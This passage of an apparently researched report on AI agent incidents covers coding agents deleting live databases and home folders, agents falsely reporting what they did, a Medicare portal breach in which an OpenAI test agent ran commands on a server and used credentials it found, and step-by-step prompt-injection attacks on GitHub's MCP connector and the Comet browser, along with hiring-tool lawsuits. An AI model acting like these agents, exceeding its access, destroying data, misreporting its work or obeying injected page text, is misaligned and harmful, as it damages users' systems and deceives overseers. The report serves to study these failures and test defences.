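When Lemkin questioned it, the agent replied that it had panicked after some queries returned nothing. Such confessions, which news stories often quote, are weak evidence of the cause, because a model responding to an accusing question writes something that fits the conversation and may not match what the program did. Replit's agent also misreported its actions and told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, which he later did.

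Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who runs the course site DataTalks.Club, lost its live systems while using Claude Code to update a new website. The agent was working with Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud systems and keeps a list of what it manages. It ran "terraform destroy", which deletes everything on that list. This erased the site's network, its services and a database with years of course data, instead of just clearing away duplicates. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. If the list on a new computer is missing or out of date, it does not match what is running. Amazon's support staff later helped Grigorev recover the database.

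PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, lost its live database in April 2026. Index.vn, a Vietnamese website, gives the most detailed account of how it happened. A coding agent running in Cursor needed access to the company's account with Railway, its cloud host, and found a key in a file unrelated to its task. Someone had created the key to manage a web domain, but Railway had no way to limit what a key could do, so this one could also delete data.

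Railway carried out the deletion immediately, without asking for confirmation. It kept the backups in the same place as the original data, so a single request removed both, as HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* reports. The newest surviving copy was three months old. The OECD puts the outage at 30 hours. Audience Intelligence's *Clear the cache* says PocketOS recovered its data after two days, but the page dates the event a year too early, so the recovery claim needs a better source.

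In IANS's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026), security advisers blame excessive access, fragile backups and a design that let one failure damage everything. PocketOS is strong evidence for the access explanation, because the agent deleted a database with a key it had found that should have worked only for a web domain. A safer model might have asked for a key instead, which would also have prevented the loss. But a key limited to the domain would have prevented it even if the model had not asked.

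### Deleted home folders and photographs

OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models on 9 July 2026, and complaints about deleted files followed within days. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, the investor Matt Shumer reported losing most of the files in his Mac's home folder, which holds a user's documents and settings. He was running Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in its highly autonomous Ultra mode. During a cleanup, a second agent reviewing the work mistook his home folder for the one to delete and ran "rm -rf", a command that deletes a folder and everything in it without asking. Shumer stopped the process before it deleted the rest.

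Another developer, Joey Kudish, described a similar mistake. According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, the agent finished his task correctly and then began a cleanup he had not requested. It gave a second agent an incorrect or incomplete path, and that agent started deleting his home folder. Kudish recovered his files from backups.

OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), said that Codex's deletions of home folders mostly happened when users had given it full access without a sandbox or automatic review. He said the model had tried to point $HOME, the variable that holds the location of the user's home folder, at a temporary folder, but had deleted the home folder by mistake.

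The users had therefore removed protections that might have stopped the command. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, OpenAI still accepts that the deletions should not happen even in unprotected mode, but describes them as extremely rare. Nobody outside the company can check this without knowing how many sessions ran with full access.

The choice of model also appears to affect the risk. eWeek reports that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 was slightly less reliable than GPT-5.5 at leaving protected user data untouched. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, quotes an example from the system card that OpenAI published before the release. When asked to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3, the model could not find them where it looked, so it deleted 5, 6 and 7. A company that upgrades its model may therefore change its risk without changing any access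 setting.

Full access does not explain every case in which a coding agent destroys data. The security vendor Adversa AI lists nine such cases in fourteen months and estimates that disabled safety settings account for about half. Some of the others happened with the permission system turned on, and in one the agent had just acknowledged an instruction not to run anything. Most of the agents were doing ordinary tasks, such as clearing a cache, and the damage came from how a shell interprets commands. A misplaced quotation mark, for instance, can change which folder a command applies to.

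People who never write code can face the same danger. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general work on a computer's files, deleted a user's photographs, which Wang and colleagues count as real-world harm. They also recreated a Cowork deletion involving iCloud placeholders, small files that stand in for documents Apple's service has moved off the computer. Deleting a placeholder can also delete the stored document. At least four earlier models repeated the mistake in the recreation, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not. Such deletions are not coding incidents, because Cowork was not writing software, but a buyer should still inspect its file permissions as closely as a coding agent's.

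### The outage at Amazon

In December 2025, a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, affected a service that customers use to examine their costs. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, summarises a press report that an engineer had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, try to fix a problem on its own. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) adds, from press coverage, that the agent decided to delete part of the live system and recreate it.

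Amazon disputed the story the next day. It blamed "a misconfigured role", meaning a set of permissions that was set up incorrectly, and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It also described the outage as a singular incident. Some critics thought this reply was too protective of a product Amazon sells.

The two accounts are compatible, because the agent chose to delete something its role allowed it to delete. If Amazon is right about the role, the case supports the idea that access explains the damage. Adversa AI describes a closely matching case in which the agent inherited an engineer's elevated permissions and so bypassed a two-person approval rule. An engineer with the same role could also have deleted the system, but might have hesitated. To separate the agent's contribution from the role's, an investigator would need to know how often people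 with those permissions had handled similar faults without an outage.

### What larger collections add

Individual cases can't show which kinds of failure are common. Two studies from 2026 collected many more, and Wang and colleagues' catalog provides a third comparison:

| | Al Hasan and Biswas | Halamish and Tokarev | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of records | Issues on GitHub for 13 AI models and coding tools | Incident databases, press and practitioners' reports | Reports found through web searches |
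| Records screened | 16,586 | 7,246 | 253 |
| Cases compared | 547 confirmed failures | 137 with real-world damage | 72 harms in the wild |
| Cases with lost or deleted data | 170 (31%) | 65 (47%) | 32 (44%) |

Al Hasan and Biswas started with 16,586 issues, which are public posts where users report faults to a software project. Three language models narrowed these to 789, and three people then read those and removed setup errors, feature requests and ordinary bugs. Each remaining failure could have several labels. The most common was breaking a user's explicit instruction (221 cases), followed by destructive operations (134) and bypassing access controls (100).

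The team rated 326 of the 547 failures (60%) as high or critical. High meant severe harm that took extensive work to repair, and critical meant immediate, irreversible harm. In one critical case, Claude Code set up an Azure database costing $375 a month for 35 megabytes of data, and the developer noticed only when a bill for $2,400 arrived six months later. The 60% figure depends on which failures users chose to report, and users are more likely to report a lost project than a small annoyance.

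Bug fixing and setup or configuration account for more than 65% of the failures. Documentation accounts for 46 cases and optimisation for 18. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that tasks that change a system are much more dangerous than read-only ones, but they warn that their data can't show how often each kind of task fails. Developers may ask agents for bug fixes far more often than for documentation.

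Severity gives a better comparison because it covers only tasks that have already gone wrong. About 65% of the failures in bug fixing and 68% of those in setup were high or critical in severity. For documentation and optimisation, more than half were medium or lower. The difference is consistent with the access explanation, but documentation and optimisation aren't read-only tasks, since both usually involve editing files. An agent that writes documentation may also have the same shell access as one that fixes bugs. Because the study compares tasks rather than permissions, it can't show how much harm a company would avoid by removing shell access.

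Many users also received false reports of what the agent had done. Al Hasan and Biswas applied 189 labels for unsupported claims, fabricated evidence and false assurances. One developer told an agent to add code without modifying existing code. The agent changed a configuration file, which stopped the system from starting, and then falsely claimed to have reversed the change. Anyone investigating a failure should therefore check the agent's summary against the database's logs and the repository's record of changes.

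Halamish and Tokarev work for Cyera, which sells data-security products and so stands to benefit if the problem looks large. They found 188 cases in which an AI system harmed a company's live systems without an attacker, but this is best treated as a rough figure. Models sorted the records, and people then reviewed them. Of the 137 cases with real-world damage, 65 are deletions according to the text, but 69 according to the chart. The three main categories add up to 218, more than the 188 cases, and Halamish and Tokarev don't explain any overlap. Some examples are hard to attribute to an agent, such as customer records from a Sears chatbot that were in a publicly accessible database.

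Cyera says almost all the deletions involved a coding agent with shell or repository access and no confirmation step. This helps explain how the deletions happened, but an agent without such access could hardly have deleted code or a database. Testing whether the access made deletion likely would require knowing how many agents had the same access and deleted nothing. Cyera found 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which it attributes to companies letting agents act unattended. Wider use of agents could also explain the rise, and Cyera has no measure of how widely they were used.

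Cyera used reports from Claude Code's public issue page, as did Al Hasan and Biswas, so some failures may appear in both studies and the totals should not be added together. Claude Code is also popular and its issue page is busy, so its frequent appearance in these studies is not evidence that it is less safe than its competitors.

In Wang and colleagues' catalog, at least 19 of the 72 real-world harms, or more than a quarter, came from coding agents acting on the wrong target.

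An agent labelled "wrong target" may also have had excessive access. When a report names several causes, Wang and colleagues record the one closest to the agent's decision, so they label an agent that deletes the wrong database "wrong target" even if its credentials were far too powerful. The catalog is good evidence that agents confuse targets, but it can't show how many of those agents had more access than they needed.

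### How private code gets out

Attacks on coding agents can make private code leak out or bring hostile code in. The first kind works much like the theft of email. In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated it with GitHub's MCP server, a connector that lets an agent work with a user's repositories:

1. An attacker posts an issue containing hidden instructions in a developer's public repository.
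2. The developer asks an agent to look through the open issues.
3. The agent follows the instructions and reads the developer's private repositories.
4. It copies the private material into a proposed change to the public repository, where the attacker can read it.

The attacker doesn't need the developer's password, because the agent already has a single token that GitHub accepts for both the public and the private repositories. The attack was demonstrated but has no known victim. If the token had been limited to the public repository, the agent could not have copied any private code.

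Agents have also published private material without an attacker being involved. The AI Incident Database lists a report that coding agents exposed more than 13,000 internal images from hundreds of organisations in public GitHub repositories. Wang and colleagues describe similar cases, in which agents uploaded internal screenshots under employees' accounts, and class them as unchecked authority.

### How hostile code gets in

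An attacker can also change software that developers install. In July 2025 someone altered the public code of the editor extension for Amazon Q, a coding assistant, adding an instruction to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon released the altered version, but an error in the code prevented the instruction from running, and Amazon reported no harm to customers. Al Hasan and Biswas treat the case as a narrow escape, so it counts as a near miss, even though customers installed the altered version.

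The attack on Nx, a popular set of packages for building software, did cause harm. In August 2025 criminals published altered versions of the packages. When a developer installed one, a script searched the developer's computer for credentials. If Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q was installed, the script also instructed the agent to search for files that might contain secrets. The script then uploaded what it had found to a public repository under the victim's GitHub account.

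Coding agents only partly explain the Nx thefts. They made it easier to search the disk, but the malicious package's script was already running with the developer's permissions and could have searched without them.

The agent mattered more in the attack on Cline's issue-sorting workflow. Anyone who can post an issue on GitHub can send text to such a workflow. If the agent can also reach the credentials for releasing software, or a system that holds them, a stranger's text can affect every customer who installs the next version.

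Researchers have spent more time on another risk, which has so far caused little recorded harm. A model writing code sometimes names a package that doesn't exist, and an attacker could publish a malicious package under that name. Al Hasan and Biswas cite an experiment that found more than 205,000 different invented names in 576,000 code samples. They found six papers on invented packages but only one case among the 547 failures they examined. Some cases may have gone unnoticed, because a developer who installs a working but malicious package has no obvious fault to report.

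Prompt injection has caused little recorded harm so far, but one altered package can reach thousands of developers, while a mistaken deletion usually affects one project. An insurer covering many software companies should therefore consider both how often each client's agent makes mistakes and how many clients install the same tools.

### Inspecting a coding agent's setup

Before the agent runs any commands, a buyer should sign in as the agent would and search every folder it can open for keys and passwords, including files unrelated to its work. The buyer should then find out from each service what every key allows, because the PocketOS incident shows that a key's name or original purpose can be a poor guide.

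To find out which database the tests use, the inspector should compare the address in the test settings with the live system's address. The setting's name is not enough, because in the Lemos case the address for the test database led to the live one. The inspector should also read the tests' setup and cleanup steps for commands that empty or rebuild tables. If both databases are on the same server, the inspector also needs to check whether the test account can change live records. Nobody should run the tests until the inspector has ruled out a live connection.

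The inspector should also check whether any credential the agent can reach can delete the backups, then restore a recent copy to an empty system and time how long it takes. The same test is worth doing for personal files if the agent works on an employee's computer, because a repository holds only files the developer has saved to it.

To test the agent, the inspector can build a disposable project with no real credentials and no connection to live systems, then ask the agent to fix an ordinary bug. The project can include an invented key in an unrelated file and a test setting that points to a second dummy database labelled as live. The inspector can then check both databases' logs to see whether the agent used the key or changed the wrong database. The inspector should repeat the task several times, and again whenever the model changes, because an agent that is careful in one session may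 not be in the next.

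## Judging browser agents that use signed-in accounts

A coding agent gets much of its access from keys and passwords in files, which an inspector can search for before the agent starts. A browser agent's access comes from the accounts its user has signed in to, and these can change several times a day. Researchers have shown how an attacker could use those accounts through the agent, but confirmed losses are rare. At most 7 of the 17 browser incidents in Wang and colleagues' catalog caused harm in real use.

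### What the agent inherits

At each step, the model behind a browser agent receives the current page as text, a screenshot or both. It then chooses an action, such as opening a URL, clicking a button or typing into a field.

An agent in its user's everyday browser has access to every open session and any stored card details. If a session has expired, the browser may fill in a saved password, and if the user's webmail is open, the agent can read the one-time codes that other sites send there.

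A browser agent is hard to place on the four-level access scale because its access changes with the accounts its browser is signed in to. In the morning, an office manager's browser may be signed in only to a news site, so the agent can do little more than read. When she then signs in to her company's bank, the same agent can make payments, although nobody has changed its settings. A reviewer should therefore rate the agent by the most powerful account its browser might hold, even if that account isn't signed in on the day of the inspection.

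Some vendors run the browser on their own computers, as OpenAI does for ChatGPT Agent, so the agent starts without the user's sessions. But many tasks require an account, and once the user signs in, the agent has that session.

### Why the separation between websites gives little protection

Browsers have long enforced the same-origin policy, which stops a script on one site from reading a page from another. Without it, any page a person visited could read their webmail in the background. Cross-origin resource sharing lets a site name other sites whose scripts may read its data.

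In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib call both protections "effectively useless" against an agent that follows a page's instructions. The protections restrict a page's scripts, and the agent isn't one of them. Suppose a page of hotel reviews contains a hidden instruction to fetch a code from the user's webmail. The page's own script can't open the mailbox, but the agent can visit the webmail site separately, and the browser sends the user's token as usual. The model now has the text of both pages, so the agent can type the code into a form on the hotel site. The browser has made two ordinary visits and submitted a form, as it might have done for the user.

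A signed-in browser agent can meet the same three conditions for a data leak as an email assistant, and an attacker can put instructions for it on any page that accepts comments.

### The Comet demonstration

Artem Chaikin and Shivan Kaul Sahib work for Brave, a browser company that was developing a browsing agent of its own. In July 2025 they tested Comet, the browser of the AI search company Perplexity. They put instructions in a Reddit comment behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks on it. The attack then worked as follows:

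1. A user opened the Reddit page and clicked Comet's button for summarising it.
2. Following the hidden instructions, the agent opened the user's Perplexity account page and read the email address there.
3. It opened Perplexity's login page at an address with an extra full stop at the end. This counted as a different domain, which got around the existing sign-in, and the agent requested a one-time password.
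4. It opened Gmail, where the user was already signed in, and read the password.
5. It posted the email address and the password as a reply to the Reddit comment, where the attacker could use them to take over the Perplexity account.

The user did nothing after the first click. Comet had passed part of the page to its model without separating it from the user's request, so the model treated the comment as a command. The agent could carry out that command because the user's Gmail session was open, even though summarizing a Reddit page doesn't require access to a mailbox.

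Perplexity made a first fix within two days of the report, but Brave found it incomplete a day later. Brave's tests on 13 August suggested that the attack no longer worked, so it published the details on 20 August. Chaikin and Sahib later added that Perplexity "still hasn't fully mitigated" this kind of attack and that they had reported it again. Brave competes with Perplexity, so there is reason to look for outside confirmation that the weakness remained. The original attack is easier to assess because Brave described every step. Brave demonstrated the attack but named no victims.

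A second attack on Comet, published in October 2025, hid instructions in images. According to PPC Land's *comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*, the researchers wrote the instructions in faint blue on a yellow background. A person looking at the screenshot would not notice them, but text-recognition software extracted the words and passed them to the model. A filter that checked only the page's ordinary text would have missed them. Chaikin and Sahib conclude in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* that the problem affects AI browsers as a category.

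Brave first recommends keeping page content separate from the user's request. This helps, but the model may still follow instructions on the page. Brave therefore also recommends checking each action independently against the request and asking the user to approve sensitive actions, such as sending an email. In the Comet attack, however, the attacker got the data through a Reddit reply, so requiring approval only for emails would not have stopped it. Brave's last recommendation is to isolate agent browsing from ordinary browsing. Without a Gmail session in the isolated browser, the attack would have failed even if the model had followed every instruction on the page.

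Sahib reports in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in its browser, ChatGPT Atlas. A buyer still needs to test which protections are on by default and which actions they cover.

### How often attacks succeed

In July 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, attacked ChatGPT Agent after its release. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), CAISI found two conventional software flaws that at first seemed useless because of the product's protections. CAISI then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the whole sequence worked about half the time. It would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other sites where the user had signed in.

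The 50% rate comes from one attack by experts on a 2025 product, so it is a poor estimate of the risk from current browser agents. But the attack does show that running the browser on a vendor's computer doesn't protect the accounts a user signs in to there.

Wang and colleagues tested newer models in 2026. Their 43 rebuilds of incidents caused by injected instructions cover browsers, email, coding and other settings. Each model had three sessions per rebuild, in an offline simulation with none of the added defences that the team tested separately. The table compares the results with those for the 48 rebuilds that had no attacker:

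| Model | Sessions with harm, injected instructions | Sessions with harm, no attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 7% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 9% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 28% | 29% |

The choice of model made a large difference to attacks and a much smaller one to accidents. No harm occurred in Claude Sonnet 4.6's 138 sessions, which is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.7%. All of the rates come from running the models in the same test program. A shipped browser may have extra filters that lower the rates, or a feature that lets data leak in another way.

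Such product details affected the results. The team added missing details or extra turns to some rebuilt attacks that had failed, and reran eight of the attacks on shipped products. Each of the five current models then reproduced between zero and four of the eight. In the wider group of rebuilds, the older GPT-4.1-mini caused harm in at least half of its ten sessions on each of five attacks, including a hijack of Comet that the security company Zenity disclosed in 2026. The matched controls caused no harm.

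When a vendor quotes an attack success rate, the buyer should ask whether the test used the shipped product, which safeguards were on, and whether the attackers could revise their text after a failure. The rate also depends on whether it counts single attempts or scenarios in which the attacker could try many times.

Attack rates don't measure accidents. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a published set of 1,054 test cases, and matched 434 of them to browser agents. All 434 involve an attacker, so an agent could pass them all and still enter a restricted area while trying to answer an ordinary question.

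### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered non-public parts of a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The site publishes statistics and is separate from the systems that handle individual claims. The event's title on the AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page refers to a "research task" without identifying who set it.

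OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) states that the access happened "during internal training and evaluation". IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), citing the same statement, adds that the model was experimental, was not intended for release and lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. The event should therefore be classed as harm during a developer's tests, not as a production incident.

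According to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), the model had to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. When it struggled to get the figures, it examined technical information and source code and found a way past the public pages. It then ran commands on the server, retrieved internal files and wrote new ones. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened individual patients' records.

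The agent in OpenAI's Medicare breach didn't use anyone's signed-in account. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's 10 September email to Services Australia, in which the company explained that the model made the server carry out instructions "without a private account or password". The server had a flaw in its public reporting interface. "Browser agent" describes this behaviour only loosely, and removing saved sign-ins from the agent's browser would not have prevented it.

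OpenAI reported in its email that it had no evidence the model had accessed credentials, but less than three weeks later its public statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The later version is safer to record because it is less favourable to the company.

OpenAI's review also found activity on the websites of three other Australian bodies. IT-Online reports that in New South Wales, a public crime-mapping tool gave visitors' browsers credentials for requesting its data. A model sent requests through the tool and received configuration details and logs. In Victoria, agents found an exposed access key for a health reporting system and used it to query survey statistics. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents failed to bypass access controls, and the material they downloaded appears to have been public. An agent can therefore get credentials from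 the sites it visits as well as from its user, and starting with an empty browser removes only the user's credentials.

### Rebuilding the case with a saved sign-in

In the offline rebuild by Wang and colleagues, agents used a saved sign-in to enter the restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions. The one exception was a GPT-5.6-luna session, so the other four models used the sign-in every time. No agent entered the area in the 30 controls.

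Three sessions per model is a small sample, so the team ran 30 more with GPT-5.6-luna. The model entered the restricted area in 21 of these and in none of 60 further control sessions. If the sessions are independent, its rate of entry in this simulation is probably between about 52% and 83%.

The rebuild doesn't confirm how the real breach happened, because OpenAI's email describes a route that needed no account. The team acknowledges that it has to reconstruct the mechanism when a report leaves it out. The rebuild is better read as an experiment on inherited sessions, and its results there are strong. Most of the agents used a sign-in because it was available, even though nobody attacked them and the task didn't ask them to enter the area.

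The team also tried a safeguard that refused to fill in a saved password on any site the user had not named. The team then offered the agent a button that reused the saved login session instead, and GPT-5.6-luna pressed it in 1 of 3 test sessions. Deleting a browser's saved passwords but leaving its login sessions open therefore removes only part of the agent's access.

### Why few losses are on record

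Low use is one possible reason browser agents appear in few incidents, since people may be slower to give an agent access to their bank account than to give it a coding task. But Kumar and colleagues have no figures on how much people use any type of agent, so we can't tell from their registry whether browser agents rarely fail or are used less.

Safeguards probably prevent some harm as well. Attacks that are already public rarely succeed against some current models, which suggests that safeguards help against those attacks. The low success rates are weaker evidence about accidents, since every model in the table caused harm in at least 20% of the sessions without an attacker. The team built those sessions around known hazards, so ordinary browsing should go wrong less often. Incident reports can't settle whether safeguards prevent harm. Kumar and colleagues point out that people seldom report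 a control that worked, and Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that reports rarely record whether an agent needed approval or what it was permitted to do.

The evidence for poor detection is more direct. The Medicare breach happened on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs, and emailed Services Australia 29 days later. The agency had not noticed the breach in the 83 days before the email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would cover why its systems had missed the breach.

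At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have become known without the email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* also reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that the company was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025.

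Misuse of a customer's own session could be even harder to notice. The website receives a valid token from the user's usual browser, so the visit may look normal in its logs. OpenAI could search records of its own test runs, but a small business may keep no record of what a browser agent did on an employee's laptop.

Poor detection is a better explanation for the lack of reported data thefts than for the lack of reported unwanted purchases, because a purchase appears on a card statement. Low use and small losses are more likely explanations for the lack of reported purchases, since few people would report a wrong order to an incident database if the shop refunded it. The short list of browser losses is not evidence that signed-in browsing is safe.

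### Checking profiles, sign-ins and spending

The agent should have its own browser profile, with separate sessions, saved passwords and settings. A tester can check this by opening the company's webmail, bank, shops and internal systems in that profile and confirming that each requires a sign-in. Any password manager should be off, and so should browser synchronisation, which can copy passwords and cards from the user's main profile. If the company uses single sign-on, where one login gives access to many applications, the tester should list everything the agent's login can access.

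If the task requires an account, the owner can often create one with fewer permissions. A wholesaler that wants an agent to handle refunds could ask its bank for a login that can prepare payments but not release them. The office manager would check the payee and the amount before releasing each payment. After the job, she should end the agent's session from the site's security page, since closing the tab may leave it signed in. She can confirm that the session has ended by asking the agent to open the account again.

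Some browsers let an administrator restrict which sites an agent can open. A list of permitted sites is safer than a list of forbidden ones. In one simulation by Wang and colleagues, a check blocked any path that the website's rules for automated programs disallowed. When the team put the data at a path the rules didn't mention, GPT-5.6-luna fetched it in all three sessions.

To test whether an agent follows injected instructions, the tester can build two harmless web pages. The first contains a hidden instruction to open the second, copy an invented code from it and post the code in a comment box on the first. The tester asks the agent to summarise the first page, then checks the server's log to see whether the agent followed the hidden instruction. The tester does this once with the instruction as invisible text and once with it as faint writing in an image. If the browser asks for approval,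 the tester should note whether it does so before posting the comment or only before sending emails and making payments.

The bank or card issuer should enforce purchase limits, because a limit typed into the agent's instructions works only if the model obeys it. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, two shopping rebuilds accounted for most of the few harms in control sessions, which had no trap. A virtual card with a low total limit caps the loss, and one that works only at a single named shop would also block a purchase from a look-alike site. The tester should attempt an order just above the limit, several smaller orders that together exceed it, and a subscription with a cheap first month. The issuer should decline the first order, any smaller order that would take the total over the limit, and any subscription renewal that would exceed what is left.

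## Judging HR and other enterprise tools

Enterprise tools often harm people who neither use nor choose them, such as the job applicants a hiring tool ranks and the customers whose records a company system holds. The label "enterprise AI incident" covers at least three causes: a tool's authority over decisions about people, an ordinary security fault that exposes a large store of personal data, and the manipulation of an agent connected to company systems. A buyer needs to know which one is involved because each needs a different fix. A filter for injected instructions, for example, won't correct an unfair ranking or a weak password.

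### Decision authority and technical access

The four-level access scale doesn't measure decision authority, which is the influence a system's output has over what happens to a person. Suppose the wholesaler advertises for a warehouse manager and 300 people apply. A tool reads each application and returns a score, but can't change a record or send a message, so it has only "read private data" access. The scores may make little difference if the office manager reads all 300 applications herself, but if she opens only the 20 with the highest scores, the tool has in effect rejected the other 280.

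The tool's permissions are the same in both cases, so an inspector can't tell from the settings how much authority it has. That depends on how staff use the scores, and it can grow unintentionally, for example when a vacancy attracts more applications than staff have time to read. Restricting the tool's access would do little to limit its authority, because it has to read applications to score them.

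### Amazon and iTutorGroup

Amazon began building a tool to rate job applicants in 2014. Reuters reported in October 2018 that the tool had been trained on ten years of CVs, most of them from men. It marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and CVs from graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers corrected it for these terms but could not be sure it wouldn't favour men in other ways, and Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. No one is confirmed to have been harmed, but the case shows how a model can learn bias from past hiring without being instructed to consider sex.

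The case against iTutorGroup, which hired tutors in the United States to teach online, involved a much simpler mechanism. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) alleged that the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, turning away more than 200 qualified people in 2020. One rejected applicant reapplied with a later date of birth and otherwise identical details, and was offered an interview. The company settled for $365,000 in August 2023 and denied wrongdoing. Software can apply a fixed age limit without AI, although news reports treated this as an AI case.

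### The claims against Workday

The most closely watched dispute over a hiring tool is *Mobley v. Workday*. Many employers use Workday's software to collect and process job applications. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the company in federal court in California in February 2023. Since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its software, and every employer had rejected him. The plaintiffs now allege discrimination based on race, sex, age and disability.

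The claims against Workday rely mainly on disparate impact, a legal theory under which a practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody intended that. Workday calls the claims false. In a statement quoted by HR Dive, a trade publication, the company says that its customers control their own hiring and that its technology "looks only at job qualifications", not protected traits.

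That reply doesn't fully answer the claim, because a model can use other details as substitutes for a trait. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin allowed a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities by using signs such as gaps in employment history, according to CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools*. She also allowed claims under California law from applicants who live outside the state. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the proper procedure for adding it.

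### Whether software can share in a decision

Workday's central defence is that employers make the decisions. Lin ruled on this in 2024, when the company first tried to end the case. She found no support for the argument that Workday was an employment agency, but accepted that it could be the employers' "agent". Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that this depended heavily on how much decision-making authority the plaintiffs said the AI had.

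Lin defined the boundary more exactly in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). If an employer chooses the criteria and Workday's software merely applies them, the software is no different from a spreadsheet that sorts applicants by age, and Workday would not be liable as an agent. By that reasoning, a vendor would not be liable as an agent if its software merely applied an employer's own age limit, like the one the EEOC alleged at iTutorGroup.

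Candidate Skills Match, one of the disputed features, may fall on the other side. It extracts skills from a job posting and an application, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday argued that it doesn't recommend anyone, because its software can't reject an applicant without some involvement by the employer. Lin replied that taking part in a decision covers more than automatic rejection, so an applicant the tool rated "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation. In her view, software can have decision authority even if a person always makes the final choice.

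### The state of the Workday case

The 2025 order let the plaintiffs invite other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. At that stage Lin considered only whether the allegations were plausible, so the order is not a finding that the software discriminates. More than 15,000 people have joined. That figure counts people who believe they have a claim, and the number the software harmed may be very different.

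In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to approve wider classes covering all four kinds of discrimination. They argued that the case was too costly and complex for applicants to bring individually, Hoff reported in *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (2026). Workday opposed the motion on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age group as well. The table compares the plaintiffs' theory, as lawyers describe it in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, with Workday's answers, from Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

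| What a disparate impact claim must show | The plaintiffs' position | Workday's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A significant disadvantage for a protected group | The tools learn from past hiring data and produce disparities across employers | The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages |
| A specific practice | Workday applies the same screening logic for all its customers | Two companies built the three features, and each customer switches them on and configures them |
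| A causal link | Scores and rankings shape who advances | Recruiters decide, and the expert gave no opinion on causation |

Workday's points about the expert are the most damaging if they are accurate, because a disparate impact claim needs statistics. The company also argues that there is "no evidence" that its AI scored most of the people who joined, but this may be because nobody has retrieved the records. Workday told the court in 2025 that it could identify the rating Candidate Skills Match gave an applicant if the customer consented.

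It also argues that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Fewer than one in five of these employers had a disputed feature on, so a rejection through Workday's website is weak evidence that AI scored the applicant. But the comparison can't show that the software is fair to older applicants, because most applicants for most jobs get a rejection or no answer. To test that, one would need to know whether older applicants fared worse with the features on than with them off.

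Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the age group, its members could still sue individually (Infobae, *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA*, 2026). No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate, so an incident record should list the harm as alleged.

### Suits over hidden scores

A later suit does not require proof of discrimination. In January 2026 Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a US law that requires companies that compile certain reports on people to let those people see and correct the contents. Eightfold's software ranks job applicants for large employers. According to The Independent's *Job hunters sue AI hiring firm for ranking them without their knowledge*, the plaintiffs allege that Eightfold gives each applicant a score from 0 to 5 for "likelihood of success",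 and that employers discard low scorers before a person reads their applications. Kistler, who has nearly 20 years' experience in product management, got no interview for senior roles at PayPal.

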